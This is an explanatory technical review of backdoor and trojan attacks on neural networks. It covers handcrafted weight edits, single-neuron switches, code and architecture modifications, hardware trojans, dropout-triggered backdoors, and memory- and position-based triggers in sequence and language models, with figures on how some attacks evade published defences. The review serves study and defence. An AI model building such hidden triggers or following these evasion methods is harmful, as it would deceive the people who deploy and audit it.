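For each trigger picture, Zou and colleagues chose a target label at random and measured the model's confidence in that label after the trojan fired. They tested payloads copied from a target picture by subtraction and payloads found by search. The figures are average confidences in per cent, and the values of 100.0 are rounded up.

| Target label | AlexNet, copied | VGG16, copied | AlexNet, searched | VGG16, searched |
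|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding chair | 95.6 | 26.3 | 94.4 | 91.4 |
| Accordion | 99.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reflex camera | 99.6 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| Binoculars | 20.3 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Hook | 63.5 | 58.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

The low figures for copied payloads come from the target pictures. AlexNet classified the chosen photograph of binoculars as binoculars with only 20.3% confidence, and a payload that reproduces the photograph's effect also reproduces this low confidence. An attacker could avoid the problem by picking a clearer photograph.

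Zou and colleagues conclude that a triggered trojan makes the model output the target label. Their figures support this for eight of the ten copied payloads, where the target label had more than half of the total probability and so must have come first. For the binoculars on AlexNet and the folding chair on VGG16, another label could have had a higher probability. Zou and colleagues do not report which label came first.

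The searched payloads all averaged above 90%, so an attacker with no target pictures did better overall than one with a single randomly chosen picture. But the search was supposed to stop only when confidence was within 0.01 percentage points of 99%, and the reported figures range from 91.4% to over 99.99%. Zou and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have stopped some searches early or used a different rule from the one they published. The broad result is still plausible, because the attacker can set the next layer's weighted sums freely, but the exact confidences are hard to interpret.

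### Matching a number exactly

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result and prevent an exact match. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and a different chip or software version may group the numbers differently. The grid version is even more fragile if thousands of sums all have to match.

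This is less of a problem for a vendor who sells the model on a custom chip, because every copy of the chip can do the same calculation in the same order, and the vendor can record the threshold on the chip itself. Many such chips use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order if the total fits in the available space. But whole-number sums can take fewer values, so more ordinary pictures would share the trigger picture's sum.

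The picture also has to reach the model unchanged. Resizing it or saving it again in a compressed format alters the pixels, and two photographs of the same scene are never identical, so PoTrojan is poorly suited to attacks through a camera. The published design could only make a gun detector ignore one particular picture of a gun, whereas The Register's example was a detector that ignores firearms of a particular shape. Zou's own example in the same article, of an attacker who submits "the specific picture" to an image-recognition system, was more accurate.

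### A visible addition

Jin and colleagues consider PoTrojan's added neurons an obvious limitation because they disrupt the model's structure, which makes the trojan easier to detect. A pulse function is unusual in an image classifier. The step functions in the three-neuron version are more familiar, but they still stand out in AlexNet or VGG16, whose hidden neurons use ReLU.

PoTrojan is a more credible threat from a dishonest chip vendor than from a stranger on a model-sharing site, at least to users who inspect what they download. A vendor who sells the model in a sealed chip can hide its structure from customers and control the arithmetic. Someone who tampers with a public model can do neither, because users can open the files and run the model on any machine they like.

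*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) later showed that an attacker can build a backdoor from a single ordinary ReLU neuron with a one-sided threshold, without needing an unusual function. The attacker can also rewrite the weights and bias of an existing neuron, so the structure of the network stays the same. Like PoTrojan, the attack needs no retraining and responds to an input that the attacker has chosen in advance.

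Tyukin and colleagues also address accidental firing with a mathematical guarantee. They assume the owner checks the model on a secret set of up to $M$ inputs. The attacker does not know the set, but knows $M$ and a limit on how widely the set's activations spread. For an earlier version of the attack, the probability of passing the check and still working on the chosen input is at least $1 - M2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of activations the neuron receives. With 1,000 secret inputs, this lower bound is about 2% for 10 activations and 99.9% for 20.

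For the 2021 attack, the probability can provably be as close to 1 as the attacker likes, whatever the number of activations. The proof assumes the attacker can find an input that produces almost exactly the activations the attack requires, which may be difficult in a real network. But the proof covers every possible secret set within the stated limits, whereas the PoTrojan tests covered one sample of 1,000 pictures.

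PoTrojan relies on specific inputs, so Zou and colleagues planned a version that would fire on any input containing a chosen feature. Such a trigger could still fire if the picture were resized or taken from a different angle. But it would have to respond to a range of activations instead of one recorded value, which would make ordinary pictures more likely to fire it.

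## How the condition is built into weights, code or hardware

PoTrojan's added neurons fire when a sum equals a specific value or falls in a narrow range. An ordinary ReLU neuron fires only when its weighted sum exceeds a limit, so a builder who uses ordinary neurons must choose that limit. The builder must also choose whether to put the condition in the host model's weights, the code that defines its structure, or the chip that runs it. This choice determines what access the builder needs, what trace the backdoor leaves, and whether a user can remove it by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further, often on new data).

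### The cost of a one-sided threshold

Suppose a neuron's weighted sum over ordinary inputs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\Phi(\theta)$ is the share of the curve below the threshold $\theta$, the accidental triggering rate is $1 - \Phi(\theta)$. A threshold of 3 gives about 1.35 accidental firings per 1,000 inputs, and a threshold of 5 gives about 2.9 per 10 million.

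Raising the threshold also makes the backdoor less likely to fire when the attacker intends it to. If the attacker's patch adds 6 to the weighted sum, and the rest of the picture still varies the sum as before, a patched input fires the backdoor with probability $1 - \Phi(\theta - 6)$.

| Threshold | Accidental firings per million ordinary inputs | Patched inputs that fire the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
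| 3 | 1,350 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 32 | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 84.1% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 50.0% |

In a service that handles a million inputs a day, the backdoor would fire by accident about 1,350 times daily with a threshold of 3 and about twice a week with a threshold of 5.

The attacker can improve both columns at once only by widening the gap between clean and patched inputs. If the patch added 10 instead of 6, a threshold of 5 would miss only 2.9 patched inputs in 10 million. Multiplying all the neuron's weights by 10 would not help, because it would spread out the clean sums by the same factor, so the attacker needs weights that respond to the patch and to little else.

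Real activations need not follow a normal distribution. The Laplace distribution, for example, has heavier tails. With mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it puts about 4.2 inputs in 10,000 above a threshold of 5, nearly 1,500 times as many as a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. A builder who knows only the mean and standard deviation can guarantee only that at most $1/(1 + 5^2)$, or 3.8%, of inputs will exceed that threshold. An average can also hide large differences between groups of inputs. A neuron that responds to stripes might stay near 0 on most photographs but exceed 5 on almost every photograph of a zebra.

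The convolutional layers in image classifiers apply each filter, a small set of weights, at many positions in the picture. On a 32-by-32 image, one filter may test its condition at 1,024 positions. If each position had the 2.9-in-10-million rate, up to about 3 images in 10,000 would trigger the backdoor at one or more positions.

### Spare neurons as logic gates

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can write a backdoor into a finished model's weights by hand. They start by noting that a single neuron can compute a logical operation. A ReLU neuron with two incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 computes "and", because it outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 0 for any other combination of 0s and 1s. Changing the bias to −0.5 gives "or", and a single weight of −1 with a bias of 1 gives "not". Any rule about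 yes-or-no values can be built from these three operations.

A trained network already relies on its neurons, so the attacker needs to find ones that can be changed with little loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues find them by silencing neurons one at a time and checking accuracy on about 100 images. Tampering with a single filter in a convolutional network reduced accuracy by less than 5% for about 90% of the filters.

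In each layer, the attacker picks the 3–10% of spare neurons whose activations differ most between clean and patched images. The attacker then changes their incoming weights until the two sets of activations overlap by less than 1%. In convolutional layers, a filter containing the patch's pattern has this effect, since a filter responds most strongly to its own pattern. Finally, the attacker strengthens the path from the chosen neurons to the target label. The attacker starts from a patch, but the finished backdoor has an internal trigger because the attacker sets the conditions on hidden neurons by hand.

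A single neuron is still fairly unreliable when its activations on clean and patched images overlap by 1%. If both sets of activations followed bell curves of equal width, their centres would be about 5.2 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them would fire on 0.5% of clean images. Requiring two such neurons to fire together would reduce this to 25 clean images in a million if their errors were independent, but the pair would then miss about 1% of patched images.

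Hong and colleagues tested the attack on four network designs that classified digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces. The networks gave the target label to between 96% and 100% of patched images, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points. That drop may come from damage to useful neurons, but it could also come from clean images accidentally triggering the backdoor, at a rate of up to about 3%.

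The attacker needs the full weights and 50 to 250 images similar to the training data, which are easy to get for many public models. On everyday objects, 50 images were enough for 100% success, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training images to do about as well. Injecting the backdoor took a few minutes for the standard networks and an hour for the face-recognition network.

The attack leaves the architecture unchanged, and Hong and colleagues found it difficult to identify the altered models from the statistical distribution of their weights. They did find that handcrafted models differ from poisoned ones in how sharply the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, curves around the model's current weights. In handcrafted models, the curvature was 1.5 to 100 times smaller on patched images than on clean ones, whereas in poisoned models it tends to be large and similar for both.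 But a defender can make this comparison only if they already know the patch.

Hong and colleagues do not believe that any defence can stop arbitrary backdoors, and they compare the problem to finding a hidden function in a compiled program. Verifying a property of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This is a worst-case result, and they accept that for any single backdoored network some defence would detect the backdoor. They suggest that outside trainers supply a cryptographic proof that they trained the model as agreed. Such proofs are hard to produce today, partly because training involves randomness at the hardware level. They would also be of little help to someone who downloads a model without any agreement with its trainer.

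### A single switch in the first layer

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024) removed the need for sample images in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*. Their attack, DFBA, changes one neuron in each layer before the output. The first-layer neuron switches on in response to the patch, and the neurons in the middle layers amplify its signal. The last set of weights then converts this signal into a higher score for the target label and lower scores for the others.

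Suppose the patch covers three pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the switch gives them weights of 2, −1 and 3. All its other weights are 0, so the rest of the picture has no effect. The pixel values 1, 0 and 1 produce the largest possible sum, 5, so the attacker uses them as the patch. With a bias of −4.9, the switch outputs 0.1 for the patch. Three more layers that each multiply the signal by 10 would raise it to 100.

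This design largely avoids the trade-off between preventing accidental firing and ensuring intended firing. A digital patch always gives the maximum sum of exactly 5, so the attacker can set the threshold just below 5 without missing any patched image. A printed patch would be less reliable. If the white pixels came out at 0.9 in a photograph, the sum would be at most 4.5 and the switch would stay off.

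How often the switch fires by accident depends on how often ordinary pictures come close to the patch's values. If the three pixels took uniformly random values, the example switch would fire on about 28 in a million pictures. A larger patch would make this much rarer, but real pixels are not random, and an attacker without data cannot measure the rate.

The switch takes pixels directly as input, so DFBA has an input trigger, as PoTrojan does when its builder puts it in the first layer. DFBA still shows that a backdoor can occupy very little of a network. The attacker needs only write access to the weights. Cao and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate on every dataset and model they tried, with an accuracy loss of less than 3%.

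Cao and colleagues also claim to prove, "under mild assumptions", that several existing defences cannot detect or remove the backdoor. These defences include Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small input pattern that forces one label, and MNTD, which trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. The proofs cover only specific methods, so someone might still find a "provably undetectable" switch by examining the weights. In a fully connected network, a first-layer neuron normally reads the whole picture, so one with nonzero weights for only a small area would stand out. It would be less conspicuous in a convolutional network, where every filter covers a small area.

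### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor in the weights

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which adjusts a weight only if a small change in it would affect the model's error. When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is well below zero, a small change in its incoming weights has no effect because the neuron still outputs zero. If the backdoor's neurons output zero on all the clean images, fine-tuning on those images does not change the weights that set their conditions.

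Any proof that fine-tuning cannot remove DFBA holds only if the clean data never activates the switch and training does not use weight decay. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not its neuron is active.

Hong and colleagues relied on the same principle, choosing biases that keep the backdoor neurons' activations close to zero on clean images. They then fine-tuned the models for five complete passes through images from the original task. The attack success rate fell by at most about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for backdoors made by poisoning.

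Hong and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, which removes filters that are rarely active on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. The handcrafted backdoors still succeeded at least 81% of the time. Their success rate was 9 to 27 points higher than that of poisoned backdoors on images of house numbers, but 5 to 17 points lower on images of everyday objects, so the results only partly support the claim that handcrafting makes backdoors harder to remove.

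In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian signs. A handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch, while a backdoor made by poisoning faded more slowly.

The change of dataset may explain the disagreement, because neurons that are inactive on German signs may become active on Belgian ones, which would let fine-tuning change their weights. The backdoors may also have been weaker from the start. In a separate test on everyday objects, the best of 50 handcrafted models still classified 19.6% of patched images correctly, compared with 10.1% for the best poisoned model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say only that their handcrafted baseline manipulates the parameters directly, so it is unclear whether it included the protective biases.

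Fine-tuning on data from the original task is a poor way to remove a handcrafted backdoor, though fine-tuning on a new dataset may work. Retraining from random weights removes any backdoor that exists only in the weights. In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' tests, neither the poisoned nor the handcrafted backdoors had any effect after retraining from random weights.

### One added neuron in the code

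LoneNeuron, an attack by Liu and colleagues, puts the condition in the code that defines the network. It adds a single neuron after the first convolutional layer. Before ReLU is applied, this neuron checks one binary digit in each of several selected weighted sums, typically the sixth after the binary point, and fires if the digits match a secret string of 0s and 1s.

This digit is 1 if a number multiplied by 64 and rounded down is odd, and 0 if it is even, so it has almost nothing to do with what the picture shows. For 0.71, the product is 45.44, which rounds down to 45, so the digit is 1. For 0.72, the product is 46.08, which rounds down to 46, so the digit is 0.

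Ordinary neuron arithmetic is enough to match the pattern. To recognise 101, a neuron can use weights of 1, −2 and 1 with a bias of −1.5. It outputs 0.5 for 101 and 0 for the other seven three-bit combinations. When LoneNeuron fires, it adds its output to the layer's values, and this change passes through later layers and leads the model to output the target label.

Here a longer string makes accidental firings rarer, as a higher threshold would. A randomly chosen string of $N$ bits matches an image with probability $2^{-N}$. For 8 bits, the predicted rate is 39.1 accidental firings per 10,000 images, and Liu and colleagues measured between 36.9 and 39.5 on five datasets. For 16 bits, the predicted rate is 0.153 per 10,000, and they measured between 0.145 and 0.153.

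No accidental firings occurred with 32 bits, where the formula predicts one in about 4.3 billion tests. The experiments included somewhat more than 400 million tests across all string lengths, too few to check a rate that low.

The formula also gives an average over random strings, so a particular string can do much better or worse. If the neuron reads a corner that is black in most pictures, most pictures will produce the same digits. Nearly every string will fail to match those digits, but an unlucky one will match most ordinary pictures. An attacker can check for this before releasing the model.

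To activate the backdoor, the attacker uses the first layer's weights to find small pixel changes that produce the right digits. Many changes work for the same picture, and Liu and colleagues could generate 1,000 of them in 2 seconds or less. The changes were at most 2 to 5 brightness levels per pixel. In a survey with 213 responses, people judged 4.5% of the altered pictures to differ from the originals, compared with 4.3% for pairs of identical pictures.

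A trigger this subtle is also fragile. Only about 10% of the altered pictures still worked after the JPEG compression that many websites apply. An attacker who knows the compression setting can keep trying until a picture survives. At 80% JPEG quality, 30 rounds were enough in over 90% of cases.

The attack made every image classifier tested, including vision transformers, give all the altered pictures the target label, without changing accuracy on unaltered pictures. In a speech-recognition network, it changed only about 74–75% of the targeted words. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to limited training of the added neuron.

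An attacker must be able to edit the model's code but does not need the original data, because 200 random images were enough to train the new neuron. The backdoor increased the size of the smallest model by 0.11%.

#### Results against nine defences

Liu and colleagues tested LoneNeuron against nine published defences, and six failed completely. One of the six, STRIP, blends each input with other pictures and flags inputs whose label rarely changes. The blending destroyed the trigger pattern, so STRIP gave clean and altered pictures similar scores. ABS, a defence that scans neurons, could not activate the added neuron even when Liu and colleagues directed it to that neuron.

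The other three defences had some success:

- Februus replaces the parts of a picture that most influence the label. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 88.8% on traffic signs and 77.7% on everyday objects.
- Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. It eliminated the backdoor from a network for everyday objects while reducing accuracy from 92.6% to 89.3%, but it failed on two smaller networks.
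- SCAn looks for signs of two different populations within a class. It could detect a dataset that contained altered pictures when each class was tightly clustered, as with digits and traffic signs.

Liu and colleagues then adapted the attack to each of these three defences and reported that it escaped or largely withstood them. Their claim that LoneNeuron evades all nine depends on these changes, which they made with full knowledge of each defence. An attacker who did not know which defence a user would run might be less successful.

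#### What a user can see or remove

The most visible trace is seven extra lines of code. Liu and colleagues showed these lines to seven practitioners, and none saw an obvious problem. An anonymous reviewer of the paper, however, noticed unexplained constants in the line that selects the digits. The test was small and informal, so Liu and colleagues reasonably avoid strong claims about how hard the code is to detect.

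Fine-tuning usually changes only the last layers, so it has no effect on LoneNeuron, whose condition depends on the first layer. Retraining the whole network changes the first layer's output, so the attacker's old pictures stop working. But retraining can also reduce accuracy, which fell by between 3% and 15% when Liu and colleagues retrained ImageNet classifiers on 35,000 images. The added neuron also stays in the code, so an attacker who obtained the new first-layer weights could presumably compute new pictures.

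### Architectures that survive retraining

An attacker can set a condition on hidden neurons only if they know what those neurons compute. They cannot predict this when someone copies a model's code and trains it from random weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore built a detector that reads the original image through a side path, using fixed functions that training cannot change. Because the detector tests pixels, the backdoor survives retraining but is not triggered by internal activations.

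An added path connects AlexNet's input to a pooling layer near the end of the network. A pooling layer shrinks a grid of values by combining neighbouring ones. The first version of the path detects a three-by-three block of white pixels. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, and the detector applies $(e^{x} - 1)^{10}$ to each value $x$. White becomes about 224, black about 0.01 and mid-grey 0. The detector then takes the lowest result in each three-by-three area, so a single dark pixel cancels the signal.

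Many ordinary photographs contain small white areas, so the second version responds to a checkerboard. It calculates one score for white and another for black in the same small area, then multiplies them. An all-white area has a low score for black, which keeps the product small.

If ordinary training images accidentally set off the detector while the user trains the model, training may adjust the other weights to cancel its effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that networks could learn to do this with some of their backdoor designs. They also ran an automated search for backdoored architectures, but the backdoors it found had only weak effects, and the networks unlearned them within a few epochs of fine-tuning.

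The checkerboard version worked much better. The researchers retrained a network from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities, and adding the checkerboard to pictures reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. In one example, the network labelled every picture containing the checkerboard as Will Smith. Accuracy on pictures without the checkerboard fell modestly.

The attacker could not have chosen the label "Will Smith" in advance, because the path feeds the same kind of disturbance towards every label, and the weights that the user trains determine which one the network outputs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that an attacker could choose the label by using an architecture that connects differently to different labels, but they did not test one.

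To carry out this attack, someone only needs to influence code that other people reuse. The sign of tampering is a direct path from the input to a late layer, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture that has one. Such a path would be easy to spot in a standard network but harder to spot in one designed by an automated search, because its connections are already irregular.

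Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, adapted the side path to a less visible trigger, in a paper that they revised in 2025. Their detector multiplies each pixel value, scaled to between 0 and 1, by 10,000 and rounds it. It then counts how many of the results are even. If the count is $c$ and the required count is $\beta$, the detector outputs

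$$A = e^{\alpha(c - \beta)}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the signal grows. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a count 100 below the limit gives about 0.00005 and a count 100 above it gives about 22,000. The attacker raises the count by changing pixel values by at most 1 brightness level.

Ma and colleagues give the example of requiring 900 even values out of 1,000. A scanned page that was 90% pure white would trigger this detector without an attacker, because pure white becomes 10,000 and pure black becomes 0, both of which are even. A bell-curve estimate that treats each value as randomly even or odd would underestimate such accidental firing. It would give an average count of 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so reaching 900 would seem practically impossible.

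### Circuits that respond to a layer's state

A chip maker can build the condition into the hardware without changing the model's files. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, the designer has wired the network's weights into the chip, and the attacker has the complete circuit design. The attacker chooses a trigger picture and records the activations it produces in one layer. The attacker then adds a small circuit that switches on when that layer's activations closely resemble the recorded ones.

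The payload changes the outputs of selected neurons in the next layer. An algorithm chooses neurons that have a strong effect on the label and keeps the changes within the range the chip can represent. The design resembles PoTrojan, which appeared in the same year, but here the condition is built into the wiring.

The paper tests the method on two seven-layer networks, one for digits and one for everyday objects. The altered layers gave the attacker's result for at least 95% of trigger pictures, and the trojan did not change any prediction on the test data. According to the detailed results, forcing a chosen label in the digit network required altering 0.39% of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about 23, while causing any wrong label required altering 0.03%, or about 2. The abstract instead gives 0.03% as the figure for forcing a chosen label.

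These counts leave out the circuit that detects the trigger. The layer before the fifth has 15,680 neurons, and comparing all their activations with recorded values would take a lot of wiring. A smaller circuit could compare only some of them, but ordinary pictures might then match more often. The paper outlines possible circuits without specifying how close a match must be, so its results are better evidence about the payload than about how reliably a real trigger circuit would fire.

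Nobody can fine-tune weights that are wired into a chip. On a chip that accepts new weights, fine-tuning the layers before the condition would change the activations that the trigger picture produces, and the circuit might no longer detect it. The trojan leaves a physical trace, so an inspector could examine the chip under a microscope or compare its power use with that of a chip known to be clean. Normal manufacturing differences can hide a small trojan, so the paper proposes training networks to resist disturbances. An attacker would then have to alter more neurons, which should make the trojan easier to detect, but the paper does not test this.

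*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that needs no extra circuit. It exploits logic locking, a protection against factories that make and sell unauthorised copies of a chip. The designer makes part of the circuit depend on a secret key, and a wrong key causes errors. Many schemes limit the errors from each wrong key to a few input values, to make the correct key harder to work out.

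A dishonest factory can turn those rare errors into a backdoor. Suppose the designer has locked one neuron, and each wrong key makes it give a badly wrong output when its value falls within a narrow range. The factory searches for a key whose range covers the neuron's usual values for one class of pictures, then sells chips with that key installed.

The factory needs the locked circuit design and a working chip to query. It does not change the model's weights, so it cannot train the neuron to separate the chosen class from the others and has to use whatever separation already exists. In simulations with the largest network, ResNeXt29, accuracy fell by an average of 74 percentage points on the chosen class of everyday objects and 1.7 points on the other classes.

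This backdoor would be easy to notice. The chosen class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, so overall accuracy fell by about 9 points, and checking each class would show which one had failed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger is not very stealthy and suggest targeting features that appear in fewer pictures.

An attempt to make the chip give a chosen wrong label raised the share of pictures given that label by only 1.15 percentage points on average, because the key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is.

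Fine-tuning the model elsewhere would leave the wrong key in place, although it might shift the neuron's values out of the affected range. Installing the correct key would remove the backdoor. A customer could also run the same weights in software and compare the answers with the chip's. A few dozen ordinary pictures of the affected class would probably reveal the logic-locking attack, but a trojan that responds to one recorded pattern of activations would show up only if the customer happened to try a picture that produced that pattern.

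## Triggers that depend on chance, position or earlier steps

Comparing a chip's outputs with those of the same model in software works only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Some backdoors break this assumption because their trigger condition includes $s$, the state not determined by the current input's content.

### Dropout as a trigger

Dropout is a common training technique that sets the activations of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends, but Salem and colleagues leave it on and trigger the backdoor when dropout zeroes particular neurons.

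The attacker controls the training and chooses one or more target neurons and a target label. Most of the training proceeds as usual, with ordinary dropout in the layers that contain the target neurons. For a random share of the batches (the small groups of examples that a network trains on together), the attacker silences exactly the target neurons and replaces every correct label with the target label, but leaves the images unchanged. The network learns to answer normally when the target neurons are working and to give the target label when they are silent.

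The main tests used a single target neuron in the layer just before the output. A simple set of weights would be enough to do this. Suppose the target label's score has a bias of +20, and the target neuron normally outputs 5 and connects to that label with a weight of −4. The neuron then contributes −20, which cancels the bias, so the rest of the network determines the prediction. When dropout sets the neuron's output to zero, the +20 remains and the network predicts the target label. The output layer receives the same zero when the neuron is inactive without dropout, so the neuron has to be active on nearly every ordinary image. The handcrafted backdoors and DFBA instead use neurons that stay inactive until the backdoor is triggered.

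After training, the attacker lowers the dropout rate, for example to 0.1%, and keeps dropout running while the model is in use. If $R$ is the rate and a layer contains all $N$ target neurons, the probability that a query silences all of them is

$$p = R^N$$

At a rate of 10%, the backdoor fires on one query in 10 with one target neuron and on one in 100 with two. If the target neurons are in several layers, the probability that the backdoor fires is the product of the probabilities for each layer.

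Salem and colleagues call the attack "triggerless" because the attacker adds nothing to the input. However, the silencing of the target neurons is still a trigger, and it is fully internal because it doesn't depend on the input.

### Checking the success rates

Salem and colleagues trained ten models on each of three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Using one target neuron and 0.1% dropout, they submitted each test image 5,000 times and counted a success if the model gave the target label at least once. The success rate was close to 100% on all three. Accuracy was 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CelebA, or 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points below normally trained models.

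They also checked whether dropout caused other label changes. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, practically every image received only its usual label or the target label. On CelebA, about 22% of images received a different label at least once, though this happened in fewer than 0.5% of queries.

The formula gives the probability that the backdoor fires at least once in $q$ queries:

$$P = 1 - (1 - R^N)^q$$

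For CIFAR-10, the predictions come close to the reported rates but do not match them at the low end.

| Queries per image | Formula alone | Formula plus target-class images | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 45% | about 46% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 80% | about 80% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 93% | about 92% |

The third column suggests why. Salem and colleagues scored the attack on the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so about a tenth of the images count as successes on the first query even if the backdoor never fires. For 500 queries, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.39, or 45%. The adjustment matters most when the backdoor has fired for few images. With one query per image, the attack would score about 10% on this measure, although the backdoor fires on only 0.1% of queries.

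The same arithmetic suggests that the MNIST results misstate a dropout rate. The paper reports a 20% success rate with 100 queries per image at a dropout rate of "0.01%". The adjusted formula gives 11% at that rate and 19% at 0.1%, the lowest rate in the paper's list of settings.

The formula does not predict the success rate for large groups of neurons. On CelebA, a model with 50 target neurons and 10% dropout had a success rate of 15% after 5,000 queries. The predicted probability of dropping all 50 neurons at once is $10^{-50}$ per query, so this cannot have caused the successes. Many of them probably came from images that already belonged to the target class. The models also mislabelled about a third of the faces, and some of those errors would have produced the target label. Dropping only some of the target neurons may sometimes have triggered the backdoor too.

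### The price of relying on chance

The dropout backdoor is as likely to fire on an ordinary user's query as on the attacker's, so its accidental triggering rate equals the attacker's chance of success on each query.

With one target neuron and a dropout rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 queries on average. Salem and colleagues point to face-recognition logins, where the attacker would no longer have to hold a sticker at the right angle to the camera. But if the login locks after five failed attempts, the attacker would have only about a 0.5% chance of success. A higher dropout rate reduces the number of queries needed but damages the model. With one target neuron and 10% dropout on CelebA, the attack succeeded within 500 queries, but at most about 35% of images kept a consistent label.

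A more capable attacker could also fix the random seed, the starting value from which software generates its random numbers. The attacker could then work out which query will trigger the backdoor and send only that one, or time the queries so that another user's image gets the wrong label. The attacker would have to count every user's queries, which would be hard on a busy service that spreads its work over many machines.

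Leaving dropout on during prediction is also noticeable. Deep-learning software has a standard setting that turns dropout off for prediction, so a user who takes only the weights and runs them in the usual way removes the trigger. The attacker therefore has to control the code or the server as well as the weights.

Even a customer with only query access can submit the same image repeatedly and compare the confidence scores. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, 0.1% dropout silences at least one neuron on 63% of queries, which would shift the scores slightly even when the label stays the same. Salem and colleagues found the scores almost identical across queries, but a model without dropout should repeat them to within rounding error. Some developers leave dropout on to estimate a model's uncertainty, so varying scores warrant investigation but don't prove a backdoor. Salem and colleagues do not discuss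 whether someone deploying the model would notice. They argue that STRIP and Neural Cleanse, which look for the effects of input triggers, would miss the attack, but did not test either.

### A trigger that an agent remembers

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries numbers forward from each step to the next. These numbers can preserve the effect of a trigger that is no longer in the input. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, built such a backdoor into an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design whose units each store a value called the cell state. At step $t$, the stored value is

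$$c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t u_t$$

where $u_t$ is a new value computed from the current input and the previous step's outputs. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old and new values the unit keeps. Suppose a cell holds 0, and a trigger makes $i_t$ and $u_t$ both equal 1 for one step. The cell now holds 1. If $f_t$ then stays at 1 and $i_t$ at 0, the cell keeps that value indefinitely. If $f_t$ is 0.9, the value falls to 0.12 after 20 steps.

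Yang and colleagues trained an agent to cross a square grid without falling into holes. It could see only the nine squares around it. The user wanted it to reach the top right corner, but the attacker wanted it to reach the top left after seeing a coloured patch. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. In some training runs, the patch appeared for a single step at a random time, and from then on the agent earned its reward only at the attacker's corner.

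After training on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes, the agent ran 1,000 trials on each of several other layouts. The figures are the shares of trials in which an agent reached the correct corner, which was the attacker's corner if the patch had appeared.

| Grid | Clean agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, patch shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
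| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The 0% result reflects one failure repeated 1,000 times, because every trial on an empty grid is identical. In that failure, the agent went to the attacker's corner without ever seeing the patch. Such accidental activation probably also explains most of the failures on the largest grid, since the agent had little trouble crossing it when the patch was present. Yang and colleagues found that accidental activations mostly happened on layouts unlike the training ones.

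Yang and colleagues then recorded the LSTM's internal values over 350 runs, with the patch always appearing at step 12. Some units did not react, and others reacted briefly and returned to normal. A third group, found only in the backdoored agent, shifted and stayed shifted. When they changed some of these units' values by hand, the agent switched from one corner to the other and still avoided the holes. The switch worked in both directions, which is good evidence that these units carry the agent's goal, although the paper does not say how often it worked. On the empty 23 × 23 grid, a unit of this kind shifted at around step 24 with no patch in view.

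This began as an input trigger, because the builder specified a patch. One step later the patch is gone, and only the stored values determine where the agent goes. A tester who looks at the agent's current view would find nothing wrong, but one with a full record of what the agent saw could replay it in order and reproduce the stored values. The condition therefore still depends on input, including everything the agent saw earlier.

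### Length and position in a language model

Most language models are transformers, which compare tokens in a step called attention. Attention alone takes no account of token order, so the model also receives information about each token's position. In MetaBackdoor, Wen and colleagues used this positional information as a trigger. They added training examples of a chosen length that carried the attacker's answer but contained no special word or phrase. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length.

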